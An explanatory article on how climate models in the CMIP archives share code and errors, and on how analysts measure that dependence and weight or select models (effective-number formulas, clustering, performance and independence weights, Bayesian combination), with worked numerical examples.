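CMIP7 should make basic facts about shared components easier to find. Before groups can publish a model's output, CMIP requires them to register the model and supply its Essential Model Documentation, a set of machine-readable records. According to CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD*, these records list each component with its version and grid. If two models run the same version of an ocean component on the same grid, their documentation points to the same record, so a program can find the match without anyone searching through papers.

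The documentation also has records for families of components and of whole models, partly to support the study of model ancestry, but groups are not required to fill them in. CMIP's *Earth System Model Families* had 16 entries in April 2026. None of the nine record types is devoted to tuning, so an analyst will still have to look for tuning targets in each model's own papers, which may not list them.

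### A lineage table

A lineage table has one row for each model and one column for each part that models might share. The analyst should choose columns that suit the question, leave out physics that nobody disputes, and enter names with version numbers. Unknown entries need a question mark, because a blank could look like evidence that nothing is shared.

The example below covers four CMIP6 models: TaiESM1 from Taiwan, CMCC-CM2-SR5 from Italy, and BCC-CSM2-MR and CAMS-CSM1-0 from two institutes in China. The components come from the IPCC's list, and the atmosphere components' families come from Kuma and colleagues.

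| Model | Atmosphere (family) | Ocean | Sea ice | Land | Aerosols | Tuning targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaiESM1 | TaiAM1 (CCM) | POP2 | CICE4 | CLM4.0, modified | SNAP | ? |
| CMCC-CM2-SR5 | CAM5.3 (CCM) | NEMO3.6 | CICE4.0 | CLM4.5 | MAM3 | ? |
| BCC-CSM2-MR | AGCM3 (CCM) | MOM4 | SIS1 | BCC_AVIM2 | MACv2-SP | ? |
| CAMS-CSM1-0 | ECHAM5_CAMS (ECMWF) | MOM4 | SIS1 | CoLM | MACv2-SP | ? |

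By Boé's rule, the Taiwanese and Italian models share two of the four main components, sea ice and land. The two Chinese models share ocean and sea ice, and they also use the same aerosols. No other pair has a component with the same name.

The models group differently by atmosphere component. The first three atmosphere components have unrelated names but all descend from CCM, which only the family tree shows. An analyst studying climate sensitivity should therefore suspect that the first three models are related and that CAMS-CSM1-0 is separate. For ocean currents, the two Chinese models are the most likely near-duplicates, while the other two have their own ocean components.

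The table does not show how many independent models there are in either case. The three CCM descendants might differ from each other as much as unrelated models do, as many CCM models in CMIP6 did in their sensitivity. The analyst would have to compare the three models' results to find out.

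## Measuring how alike the models' outputs are

Comparing models' outputs is a poor way to find out which modeling groups copied each other's code, but it is more directly relevant to double counting, because related models distort an average most when their outputs are nearly the same.

### Family trees built from results

Masson and Knutti (2011) and Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) built family trees of climate models from simulated surface temperature and precipitation. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, they used control runs.

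Their technique, hierarchical clustering, starts with a distance for every pair of models, such as the typical difference between their maps. The analyst joins the two closest models into a cluster, recalculates the distances from that cluster to the remaining models, joins the next closest pair, and continues until all the models are in one cluster.

Suppose the distances are 1 between A and B, 4 between A and C, 5 between B and C, 6 between C and D, 7 between A and D, and 8 between B and D. A and B join first, at a distance of 1. Their average distance to C is 4.5, which is less than the distance of 6 between C and D, so C joins them next. D joins last, at 7, the average of its distances to the other three. In the finished tree, short branches connect A and B, and a long one leads to D.

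Abramowitz and colleagues report that the trees closely matched which components the models shared. But clustering produces a tree from any set of distances, including random ones, so an analyst also needs to know how similar the outputs of unrelated models would be by chance.

### Distances between compressed outputs

Sanderson and colleagues addressed this for 36 CMIP5 models. They measured distances in four steps:

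1. For each model, they averaged every calendar month over 1970–2000 for seven variables, including surface temperature, precipitation and reflected sunlight. They put the results on a common grid and divided each variable by a measure of its observed month-to-month variation, which made degrees and millimetres comparable. Each model was now a list of 358,248 numbers.
2. They subtracted the average of the 36 lists, leaving each model's departures from the ensemble.
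3. They applied singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. Neighbouring grid cells tend to be too warm or too cold together, so a few patterns can stand in for thousands of cells. They kept nine patterns and gave each model a score on each.
4. They calculated the distance between models *i* and *j* from their scores, where *uᵢ₁* is model *i*'s score on the first pattern:

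*δᵢⱼ* = √[(*uᵢ₁* − *uⱼ₁*)² + … + (*uᵢ₉* − *uⱼ₉*)²].

All nine patterns count equally in this distance, although the first ones account for more of the differences between models, so the number of patterns matters. With three or fewer, even very short distances could easily arise by chance, while with 15 or more, noisy details increase the distance between closely related models. The results hardly changed with between eight and twelve patterns.

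Sanderson and colleagues then generated 100,000 random sets of 36 points with the same overall spread. Some real pairs of models were closer together than any pair in the random sets, and intermediate distances were rarer than in those sets. The models formed tight clusters with gaps between them. Chance variation in the weather contributed little to this pattern, since runs of one model from different starting states were only about a tenth as far apart as the average pair of models.

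With all seven variables included, every close pair was one that Sanderson and colleagues would have expected from the models' ancestry. Some of these pairs were models from different institutions, such as HadGEM2-AO and ACCESS1-0, which share much of their code.

### Correlated errors

To see whether two models make the same mistakes, an analyst has to subtract the observations from each model's output, because the distance between the models doesn't show this. Jun, Knutti and Nychka did this in *Spatial Analysis to Quantify Numerical Model Bias and Dependence* (2008) for average summer and winter temperatures in 1970–1999 and for the temperature trends over those years. They started with 20 models and left one out of most of the analysis because its output seemed faulty.

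A model's bias map is its temperature map minus the observed one. If two models are both too cold over the Himalayas and too warm over the Southern Ocean, their bias maps are positively correlated. Jun and colleagues estimated these correlations at each location by averaging over the surrounding area.

It is hard to decide when a correlation between two models' biases is too high to be a coincidence. Jun and colleagues mapped each model's bias across 1,656 cells, but a model that is too warm in one cell is usually too warm in the next, so the cells contain far fewer than 1,656 separate pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical description of how each model's bias varies from place to place, used it to simulate unrelated models, and compared the real correlations with the simulated ones. Most of the models' bias patterns were correlated, and those of models from the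 same institution were highly correlated.

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) extended the comparison to 24 CMIP3 models and 35 quantities, including winds, clouds, rainfall and ocean salinity. In the Northern Hemisphere, the average correlation between two models' errors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. Every model's errors also resembled the ensemble's average error. For winter precipitation, the correlation with that average ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 across models.

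To look for relationships beyond this common pattern, Pennell and Reichler removed from each model's error map the part that matched the ensemble's average error. The typical correlation between models then fell to about zero. Nine pairs still correlated above 0.28, the level they took as significant, and in each pair the two models came from the same centre or shared code. When they built a tree from the remaining correlations, all clusters of more than two models joined at levels that chance could explain, except for a group of three models from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies.

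The correlation between two models' errors depends on the pattern of the errors, not their size. Two models with the same pattern of bias have a correlation of 1 even if one bias is ten times the other. A constant offset doesn't affect correlation either, so adding a one-degree warm bias everywhere in every model would not change the correlations between their error maps.

### From correlations to a number of models

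Analysts often want to turn these correlations into an effective number of models, the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the dependent set. The same problem arises whenever people combine sources of information. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on their joint precision is often remarkably low.

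The simplest case has *n* models whose errors all have variance *s*² and whose pairs all have the same error correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

For *k* independent models it would be *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number:

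*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 30 models and *r* = 0.3, *k* is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 30 / 9.7, or about 3.1. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation adding models can never raise it above about 3.3. The first few models provide most of the benefit. Five count as 2.3, ten as 2.7, and a hundred as just under 3.3.

This formula gives the number of models with uncorrelated errors around the real value that would produce an equally precise average, so its standard of independence is truth plus error. Like the exchangeability that Sansom and colleagues assume, it also requires every pair of models to be equally dependent, which is not true of an archive with near-copies.

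The count can be low even when no group has copied another. If reality is one more draw from the same distribution as the models, *r* is 0.5 and the count cannot exceed 2, which means only that averaging can at most halve the error variance of a single model. Such an ensemble could still contain dozens of different ideas about how clouds work, and its spread could be a good guide to the uncertainty.

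The formula therefore mixes double counting with shared error. The ceiling of 1/*r* comes from the error that remains common to all pairs, which no selection of models from the set will remove.

### Published counts

Pennell and Reichler did not use this formula. One of their methods starts from a table of the correlations between all pairs of models and calculates its eigenvalues, *λ₁* to *λₙ*, which measure how much of the variation lies along each separate pattern of error. The effective number is

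(*λ₁* + … + *λₙ*)² / (*λ₁*² + … + *λₙ*²).

If all the models have the same errors, only one eigenvalue is above zero and the result is 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, all the eigenvalues are equal and the result is *n*.

Pennell and Reichler's other method compares places instead of models. For pairs of distant places, it correlates the 24 models' errors at one place with their errors at the other. If the models are independent and the errors at the two places are unrelated, these correlations should scatter around zero, with less scatter the more models there are. After a standard transformation of the correlations, the expected variance for *m* independent models is 1/(*m* − 3). They measured the variance and solved for *m*. The variance would be about 0.05 for 24 independent models, whereas a variance of 0.17 would imply only nine.

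| Ensemble and source | Models | Method | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, Pennell and Reichler | 24 | Eigenvalues, common error removed | 7.5 |
| CMIP3, Pennell and Reichler | 24 | Distant places, common error removed | 9 |
| CMIP3, Pennell and Reichler | 24 | Eigenvalues, common error kept | 3 to 4 |
| CMIP5, Sanderson and colleagues | 36 | Distances, smaller radius of similarity | 22.5 |
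| CMIP5, Sanderson and colleagues | 36 | Distances, larger radius of similarity | 15.5 |

The CMIP3 figures of 7.5 and 9 are averages over the 35 quantities for the Northern Hemisphere. Both methods gave an effective number about two models higher in the tropics. Extrapolating, Pennell and Reichler estimated that one more model would add 1 to 1.5% to the information in the ensemble, compared with 4.2% if the models were independent. Closely related models explained only a little of the shortfall, since leaving out six models from the related pairs raised the effective number by less than 10%.

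The eigenvalue method gives higher counts than the formula for the average. When every pair of models has the same correlation *r*, it gives *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²], with *r*² in place of *r*. Thirty models with *r* = 0.3 count as 8.3 instead of 3.1, so an analyst should not use an eigenvalue count to calculate the uncertainty of an ensemble average.

Squaring the correlations also makes negative ones count as redundancy. Once Pennell and Reichler removed the common error, positive and negative correlations roughly cancelled, so the formula for the average would no longer have reduced the effective number of models. The figure of 7.5 is better read as a count of distinct error patterns.

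Sampling may also explain part of the shortfall. Counts were low for smooth fields, such as temperature high in the atmosphere, and high for patchy ones, such as rainfall. Pennell and Reichler suggest that small-scale features allow a wider range of outcomes, but smooth maps also contain fewer independent regions. With only ten such regions, two unrelated error maps would often have a correlation of around 0.3 or −0.3 by chance, and the eigenvalue method would count 24 unrelated models as about seven. Sampling probably isn't the whole explanation, because Pennell and Reichler found both methods reliable on artificial data, and the method that uses only distant places gave a similar answer.

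Sanderson and colleagues counted in another way. They chose a radius of similarity *D* and treated model *j* as a partial copy of model *i* to the degree

exp[−(*δᵢⱼ* / *D*)²],

which is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for distant ones. Each model then contributes 1 divided by the number of copies of it in the ensemble, including itself. Two identical models and one unrelated one contribute 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.

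The effective number of CMIP5 models is 22.5 with the smaller radius and 15.5 with the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that fewer than half of the 36 models are effectively independent, but this holds only for the larger radius. They set the radius, *D*, from the distances between nearest neighbours in their random sets, and the formula still treats two models exactly *D* apart as 37% alike. Even 36 unrelated models would therefore count as fewer than 36.

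The methods used for CMIP3 and CMIP5 differ too much for the table to show that CMIP5 was more diverse. The table also does not separate the effect of copying from that of shared error in the same way for both ensembles.

A comparable published count for CMIP6 is harder to find, although Kuma and colleagues consider dependence more pronounced there than in CMIP5. In *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, Brands compared how well CMIP5 and CMIP6 models reproduce recurring regional circulation types. The error patterns were most strongly correlated among models with similar atmosphere components, as the code families would suggest.

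*Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (Huang, Hammerling and colleagues, 2020) estimates the dependence between every pair of models as part of the projection, rather than using a single count. The estimates are based on the models' departures from the ensemble's consensus, so they leave out any error that all the models share. For 2070–2100, the complete method projected temperatures about 0.8 °C below the plain average in central North America and about 0.5 °C above it in East Asia. These adjustments were much smaller than the widths of the 90% intervals, which were roughly 3 to 6 °C.

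### When similarity misleads

Annan and Hargreaves warn that two models may be close together because both simulate something correctly. Abramowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a map of model distances on which two models are neighbours and the observations lie between them. Without the observations, the two models would look like copies.

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether some pairs of models were close together because both had converged on the real climate. They placed the observed climate in the same nine-dimensional space as the models. No model was closer to the observations than chance would explain, so convergence on the real climate probably does not account for the close pairs.

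Error correlations are less affected by similarity that comes from the models all being accurate, because the analyst first subtracts the observations from each model's output. But two excellent models with the same tiny error would still have a correlation of 1. Mistakes in the observations also enter every model's error and make unrelated models look related. Jun and colleagues considered this a minor problem for surface temperature, where the models' biases are much larger than the measurement uncertainty. It could matter more for quantities that are harder to measure.

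Models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms, which Abramowitz and colleagues call equifinality. For example, one model might have bright clouds over a dark land surface and another might have thin clouds over a bright one, yet both might reflect the observed amount of sunlight. If warming reduces cloud cover, the first model will lose much more of its reflected sunlight than the second, and their projections will diverge. An analyst who had compared them by present-day reflected sunlight would have discarded one as a duplicate.

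Adding variables makes such coincidences less likely. In this example, separate maps of cloud cover and surface brightness would expose the difference.

The reason for a close match is not always clear. Sanderson and colleagues found that the outputs of two American models, CCSM4 and CESM1-CAM5, were very similar, even though the models treat aerosols, air movement and cloud physics in substantially different ways. They suggest that tuning and the components outside the atmosphere may explain the similarity. If so, the models are dependent in a way that would not show up in a comparison of their atmosphere code. Conversely, perturbed physics ensembles have produced quite diverse behaviour from a single code base.

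Distances between models depend on the variable used to calculate them. Sanderson and colleagues recalculated their distances with subsets of the data and correlated the results with the distances from all seven variables together.

| Variables used | Correlation with distances from all variables |
|---|---|
| Surface temperature | 0.95 |
| Sunlight and heat leaving the top of the atmosphere | 0.85 |
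| Precipitation | 0.66 |
| Temperature and humidity at different heights | 0.42 |

When Sanderson and colleagues compared models using precipitation alone, the Japanese model MIROC unexpectedly came out close to a model with the American atmosphere component CAM5. They attribute this to the difficulty of describing differences in rainfall with only a few patterns. In Pennell and Reichler's study, the effective number for 24 models ranged from about 3 to 15 depending on the quantity. Similarity also depends on the region. Two models from the American laboratory GFDL had similar errors in the Northern Hemisphere but quite dissimilar ones in the Southern.

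An analyst should therefore measure similarity in the variables and region relevant to the question, then repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. If two models' outputs are similar under all of these choices and the lineage table also shows that the models share components, an analyst can fairly safely call them near-duplicates. The evidence is much weaker if the outputs are similar in only one variable and the models have no known connection.

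For projections, the analyst should also compare the changes that the models simulate. Sanderson and colleagues compared simulated warming between 1970–2000 and 2070–2100 under a high-emissions scenario, and found close relationships among the models similar to those in the present climate. This result is reassuring for CMIP5 as a whole but may not hold for every quantity. Jun and colleagues found that a model's skill at simulating average temperatures had little relation to its skill at simulating the recent warming trend.

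## Choosing between equal votes, selection and weights

An analyst who finds near-duplicates in an ensemble can still count every model equally, drop some of the duplicates or give them less weight. The simplest methods require few decisions but distinguish only crudely between models. More elaborate methods make finer distinctions, but the analyst must first choose variables, distance measures and thresholds, and those choices can change the result.

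### One vote per model

Model democracy gives every model in the ensemble equal weight. Both the IPCC's 2013 report and the 2014 US National Climate Assessment used this approach (Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti, 2017, *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*).

The main attraction of giving every model an equal vote is transparency. Anyone can reproduce a plain average, and nobody can accuse the analyst of choosing weights to get a particular result. Unequal votes require ranking the models, and the ranking depends on what the analyst compares. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti found that a model's accuracy for any single variable over North America was a poor guide to its accuracy for the same variable worldwide. Abramowitz and colleagues think many studies still use model democracy because there is no easy alternative that everyone accepts.

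Badly chosen weights can also do harm. Huang and colleagues describe an early scheme, the Reliability Ensemble Average, that gave more weight to models that matched historical data and agreed with the other models' projections. They cite a review by Chandler, which reports that such schemes often did worse in practice than plain averaging. The scheme ignored dependence between models, as Cressie and colleagues point out, so two near-copies could raise each other's weight by agreeing.

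In CMIP5, giving every model an equal vote happened to favour the better models. Sanderson and colleagues (2015) found that the models that best simulated the present climate also had the most near-copies, so a plain average already counted them more heavily. When the researchers gave less weight to models with near-copies, without also weighting for accuracy, the average moved further from the observations.

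That advantage may not last, because the number of copies also depends on licences and computer time. If a poor model became popular, equal votes would amplify its errors in the same way.

*The end of model democracy?* (Knutti, 2010) introduces the problem with a host deciding whether to put up a tent for tomorrow's garden party. The host has a newspaper forecast, the opinion of the farmer next door and a view of the sky. Knutti asks whether the host would average the three predictions with equal weight. Most people would trust some more than others, and if the farmer got his opinion from the same newspaper, it should hardly count as a separate prediction.

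Model democracy also gives one vote to each entry in an archive, and what counts as an entry is somewhat arbitrary. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti list weights for 41 model versions from CMIP5. Four of these are versions of one model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS), while the British model HadCM3 appears once. Equal votes therefore give GISS almost 10% of the total and HadCM3 about 2.4%, although nobody decided that GISS should have four times as much influence.

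### One vote per institution

Institutional democracy gives each modelling institution one vote. In *Is Institutional Democracy a Good Proxy for Model Independence?*, Leduc, Laprise and colleagues (2016) examine the assumption behind it, which they call the "same-center hypothesis": models from one institution tend to share structure, so their simulations may resemble each other. They used a subset of CMIP3 containing only institutions with more than one model or model version.

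Abramowitz and colleagues recommend one model per institution as the best general-purpose selection when the analyst does not know how people will use the results. They report that this selection reasonably approximated more detailed methods in CMIP5. It also does not depend on any particular variable, statistical measure or set of observations.

They attach the conditions that the analyst must look for near-copies submitted by different institutions, and must keep models from the same institution if their approaches differ substantially. Both conditions matter in CMIP5. Counting institutions alone would give two votes to the code that the Australian model ACCESS1-0 shares with the British HadGEM2 models. GISS submitted its model with two structurally different oceans, and several other centres submitted both a new model and an older one. Sanderson and colleagues argued in 2015 that a crude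 rule of one model per institution would discard such differences.

These checks make the method slightly more complicated than it sounds, because someone has to decide how different two ocean models must be to count as separate votes. That threshold should depend on the research question.

Abramowitz and colleagues warn that the method may stop working as institutions copy or jointly develop more of their models. Kuma and colleagues' comparison suggests that this is already a problem, since code weights brought CMIP5 and CMIP6 closer together but institute weights, applied without the checks, did not.

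### One vote per component

Component democracy uses shared components instead of institution names to decide which models count separately. Abramowitz and colleagues use the term for an approach based on Boé's component counts.

Such counts are hard to turn into votes because the only obvious option is to include or exclude whole models, and exclusion can remove many of them. An analyst who allowed only one model per atmosphere component, and treated all versions of the American component CAM as the same, would keep only one of at least ten CAM-based models among the 36 CMIP5 models in the 2015 study. Counting each major version separately would keep more of them.

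Code-family weights keep every model by splitting a vote among related models, but, as the CanAM example showed, they can give a model alone in its family a lot of influence. Neither approach accounts for how well a model simulates the climate. Abramowitz and colleagues nevertheless consider both institutional and component democracy likely to be less biased than using every available model.

### Selecting a subset

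Some users cannot work with an average. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of a farmer who wants a set of representative future summers in which rainfall, temperature, sunshine and wind are consistent with each other. Averaging several models' weather would smooth out the storms and dry spells, so the farmer is better off with complete simulations from a few models. Selection also suits searches for correlations across an ensemble, because duplicate models distort them.

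Repeatedly deleting one of the two most similar models would thin out the good models and keep isolated poor ones, because the best CMIP5 models had the most copies. Sanderson and colleagues therefore gave each model a quality score between 0 and 1, which falls with its distance from the observations. They divided that score by the model's effective number of copies, including itself, and added up the results. At each step they deleted the model whose removal left the highest total.

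Suppose two identical models each have a quality of 0.9 and an unrelated poor model has a quality of 0.2. The identical models contribute 0.45 each, so the total is 1.1. Deleting one of them leaves the total at 1.1, because the other then counts in full. Deleting the poor model instead would reduce the total to 0.9. The procedure therefore removes a duplicate first, then the poor model if the analyst continues.

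In CMIP5, the first ten deletions hardly changed the effective number of models because many of the deleted models had a near-twin. CCSM4 and CESM1-BGC, for example, differ mainly in whether the carbon cycle is active. Which twin remained was largely a matter of chance. Later deletions involved related models with real differences, and the more accurate one was usually kept. Eventually, roughly one model remained from each family.

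The average of the remaining models got slightly worse over the first ten deletions and then improved considerably as the set shrank from 28 models to 12. It was closest to the observations with 5 to 12 models and got worse again below 5. Some improvement was to be expected because the same observations determined the quality scores. This result does not show that the subset gives a better projection.

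Sanderson and colleagues let the analyst decide when to stop removing models. An analyst who only wants to remove near-copies should stop when the effective number of models starts to fall, while one who wants the most accurate average of the present climate would continue until the worst models were also gone. Removing the most closely related models left between 10 and 25 of the 36, depending on the variables and settings. A stricter quality score reduced that number considerably, while the choice of variables mattered less.

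Other selection methods can be more sensitive to how models are evaluated. Abramowitz and colleagues describe work by Herger and colleagues, who searched for the subset of models whose average best matched the observations. The chosen models changed with the variable, the method of comparison, and even the data set used for observed air temperature. Herger and colleagues also found that selecting models by accuracy alone, ignoring dependence, could give a worse average than picking them at random.

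If two reasonable criteria lead to different subsets of models with different projections, the disagreement is part of the uncertainty. As an idea for further work, Abramowitz and colleagues propose keeping all such subsets and using the spread across them, instead of combining the criteria into one score.

### Weights for performance and independence

Weighting lets an analyst reduce a model's influence without removing it. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, adapted the scores from the subset method to weight projections of sea ice. The weight *wᵢ* of model *i* is proportional to

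exp[−(*Dᵢ* / s_D)²] / {1 + sum over all other models *j* of exp[−(*Sᵢⱼ* / s_S)²]}.

*Dᵢ* is the distance between model *i* and the observations, and *Sᵢⱼ* is the distance between models *i* and *j*. Both are calculated by comparing maps of chosen variables. The analyst also chooses s_D and s_S, which determine how quickly the two exponential terms fall with distance. The analyst then divides each model's result by the total for all models so that the weights sum to 1.

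The numerator is larger for models that perform better. It would be 1 for a model that matched the observations perfectly, and it falls to about 0.37 at a distance of s_D and about 0.02 at twice that distance. All models get nearly the same performance score if s_D is very large, while almost all the weight goes to the model closest to the observations if it is very small.

The denominator is the count of full and partial copies that Sanderson and colleagues used to find the effective number of CMIP5 models. The 1 stands for the model itself. If an analyst adds an exact copy of a model, the two share the original's weight and the average stays roughly the same.

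This kind of division has a statistical justification. Cressie and colleagues consider models that scatter around a common value. If their deviations are uncorrelated, the most precise weighted average gives each model a weight inversely proportional to its variance, so a model with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight. The result can be generalized to correlated deviations. If two models have equal variances and a correlation of *r* with each other, but none with the rest, each gets 1/(1 + *r*) times the weight of an unrelated model with the same variance. The weighting formula has the same form, with the similarity score in place of *r*. But the similarity score is calculated from a distance between maps and a chosen s_S, so it may be quite different from the correlation between the models' errors.

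### A worked example

Suppose four models perform equally well, so the numerator is the same for all of them. A and B are near-copies, 0.1 s_S apart, and both project 5 °C of warming. C and D are unrelated and both project 3 °C. All other pairs are 2 s_S apart. With equal votes, the average is 4.0 °C.

The similarity between A and B is exp(−0.1²) = 0.990, and for every other pair it is exp(−2²) = 0.018. The independence scores are therefore:

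- A and B: 1 / (1 + 0.990 + 0.018 + 0.018) = 0.493 each
- C and D: 1 / (1 + 0.018 + 0.018 + 0.018) = 0.948 each

These scores add up to 2.883. Dividing by that total gives A and B about 17% of the weight each, and C and D about 33% each. The weighted average is

0.34 × 5 + 0.66 × 3 ≈ 3.7 °C,

almost the same as if the analyst had deleted B. The weights also change how strongly the ensemble supports warming above 4 °C. Half of the models project it, but they now have only 34% of the weight.

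The result depends on s_S. In the next table, the distances between the models stay fixed while s_S changes.

| s_S, compared with its original value | Weight of each near-copy | Average warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 3.99 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 3.84 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 3.68 |
| 1 | 17% | 3.68 |
| 2 | 22% | 3.87 |
| 4 | 24% | 3.97 |

If s_S is very small, even A and B count as different, and the result is close to model democracy. If it is very large, every model counts as a copy of every other, so the weights again become nearly equal. For s_S between 0.5 and 1, the average hardly changes, because the near-copies are much closer to each other than to anything else. Real ensembles also contain partly related models, so they may have no such stable range.

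### Setting the two distances

Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti used a formula of the same form for the Climate Science Special Report, part of the fourth US National Climate Assessment. They compared the models over most of North America using 12 variables, seven describing average conditions and five describing extremes such as the warmest day and the coldest night.

To set s_S, they used models with known relationships. HadCM3 and the Russian model INMCM4 have no obvious duplicates, so their independence scores should be close to 1. If a centre submitted *n* closely related versions, each should score about 1/*n*. With the chosen value, HadCM3 scored 0.98 and INMCM4 scored 0.95. Three versions of the German model MPI-ESM scored between 0.35 and 0.38, close to the intended third.

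The four GISS versions also scored about 0.38 each, so together they had about one and a half votes. Since they include two different ocean models, a total above one is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show whether one and a half is right.

The performance distance, s_D, had a larger effect on the projections. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti express s_D as a fraction of the distance between the best model and the observations. The table gives global warming from 1980–2000 to 2080–2100 under a high-emissions scenario.

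| s_D, as a fraction of the best model's distance | Share of models that hold 90% of the weight | Average warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| No performance weighting | – | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 5% (two models) | 4.1 |

Lowering s_D first reduces the projected warming and then raises it above its starting value, because at 0.1 the result depends almost entirely on two models, CESM1-CAM5 and ACCESS1-0. The weights change very fast with s_D. A model 1.5 times as far from the observations as the best one gets about a seventh of the best model's performance score at s_D = 0.8, and less than a two-thousandth at 0.4.

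The assessment used a value of 0.8 because stronger weighting increased the risk that the real climate would fall outside the weighted range. With this cautious setting, the weights changed the average projections over North America only modestly.

### Separating performance from dependence

A single set of weights can hide two large effects that cancel. Suppose that, in the four-model example, the near-copies A and B are also more accurate, with a distance from the observations of 0.5 s_D, compared with s_D for C and D. The performance scores are then 0.78 for A and B, and 0.37 for C and D.

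| Weights applied | Average warming (°C) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.00 |
| Independence only | 3.68 |
| Performance only | 4.36 |
| Both | 4.05 |

Someone who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that neither copying nor accuracy mattered. An analyst should calculate all four averages, which takes little extra work once the distances are available.

Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti found the same kind of cancellation in CMIP5, where the more accurate models tended to have more related models in the ensemble. CCSM4 had a high performance weight of 1.57 but an independence weight of only 0.43. BNU-ESM had a lower performance weight, 0.77, and a higher independence weight, 0.88. Both had a combined weight of 0.68. The small overall effect of the weights in CMIP5 is therefore weak evidence that dependence can be ignored, particularly in an ensemble where the most-copied models are less accurate.

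Performance weighting mattered in CMIP6 because some models, known as "hot models", project more warming than other evidence supports, often due to high climate sensitivity. If all models are weighted equally, the hot models raise the average and extend the upper end of the range.

In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied this type of weighting to CMIP6. Under a high-emissions scenario, the unweighted models projected average warming of 4.1 °C between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100. Weighting lowered the average to 3.7 °C, with a 66% range of 3.1 to 4.6 °C, about 13% narrower than the unweighted range. Under a low-emissions scenario, the average fell by only 0.1 °C, to 1.0 °C.

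Brunner and colleagues attribute the lower averages to the low performance weights given to some models that project high future warming. The reduction therefore mainly reflects a judgement about which models are realistic, and is not an estimate of how much double counting had inflated the average.

Dependence may still have raised the CMIP6 average, because Kuma and colleagues' code weights, which ignored performance, also lowered the average climate sensitivity. Their result can't simply be added to Brunner and colleagues', which concerns warming by a particular date rather than climate sensitivity. But the combination differs from CMIP5, where rewarding accuracy and penalising copies tended to have opposite effects.

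A hot model's projection may be far from the others because it is wrong, or because it includes something they leave out. An analyst who identifies hot models only by their distance from the ensemble average can't tell which is the case, but evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the warming observed in recent decades, can help.

The choice of variables can matter as much as the strength of the weights. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti found that weights based on all 12 variables made almost no difference to annual rainfall projections over North America. Weights based only on rainfall gave clearer increases in the northern United States and more pronounced drying along the west coast. The rainfall-only weights might be an improvement, because they use information more directly related to the question, but the result might also be a fluke, since the ranking of models by a single variable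 depends heavily on the region. Sanderson and colleagues have most confidence in a weighting variable when well-understood physics explains why it should constrain the projection.

Collins (2017), in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, a commentary on the sea ice weights, expects much harder problems with storms and regional climate change. Even for average rainfall, the models have large biases in the present climate, some of which they all share. If every model misplaces a rain belt, weighting can only favour the models that misplace it least.

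### Replicate Earth transformation

With weights between 0 and 1, an average can never lie outside the range of the models. Bishop and Abramowitz remove this restriction by allowing some models to have negative weights when they look for the combination that comes closest to an observed record.

Suppose the observed temperatures at two places are 10 and 12 °C. Model A gives 11 and 14 °C, and model B gives 12 and 16 °C, so B's errors are twice as large as A's at both places. No ordinary average of the two is better than A alone. But twice A minus B gives exactly 10 and 12 °C, because subtracting B cancels the error that the models share. A method that allows negative weights can therefore use dependence to improve the estimate, whereas ordinary weights only stop dependence from distorting it.

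Negative weights are hard to interpret because a model can't have a negative chance of being right. Bishop and Abramowitz therefore transform the models' output so that all the weights become positive while the best combination stays the same. They also rescale the spread to match the natural variability in the observations, which makes the transformed models behave like replicate Earths.

According to Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti, the resulting average had about 30% less error than the plain multi-model average. But the method chooses the combination to reduce that error, and if the errors of A and B changed differently in a warmer climate, subtracting B could make a projection worse. Sanderson and colleagues also object that the transformed models no longer represent physical systems that conserve mass and energy. A hydrologist could not safely feed their rainfall and temperature into a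 river model as if both came from one consistent simulation.

### Bayesian combination

In a hierarchical Bayesian method, the analyst does not assign weights to the models directly. Instead, the analyst describes in layers how the models' results and the observations could have arisen, and estimates all the unknown quantities together. Huang and colleagues used the following layers for temperature:

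1. The models have a consensus climate, which is unknown.
2. Each model's long-term climate differs from the consensus. A table of covariances describes how closely the differences of each pair of models are related.
3. Each run of a model equals that model's long-term climate plus chance variation.
4. The real climate also differs from the consensus, and the observations equal the real climate plus natural variation and measurement error.
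5. Part of each difference from the consensus in the past carries over into the future.

The analysis started with deliberately vague assumptions about most of the unknowns. A computer then drew many thousands of combinations of values, favouring those that fitted 81 runs of 38 CMIP5 models and two sets of observations. The result is a probability distribution for the future climate. If two models differ from the consensus in strongly related ways, the second adds little information about where the consensus lies, so the method discounts near-copies without a separate independence score.

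An advantage of this approach is that it carries uncertainty about the dependence through to the final range, whereas the weighting formula treats each similarity score as exact. In trials on artificial data with a known answer, Huang and colleagues got more bias and less accurate ranges when they left out both the dependence between models and the correlations between neighbouring places. The main trial removed both at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from treating the models as dependent.

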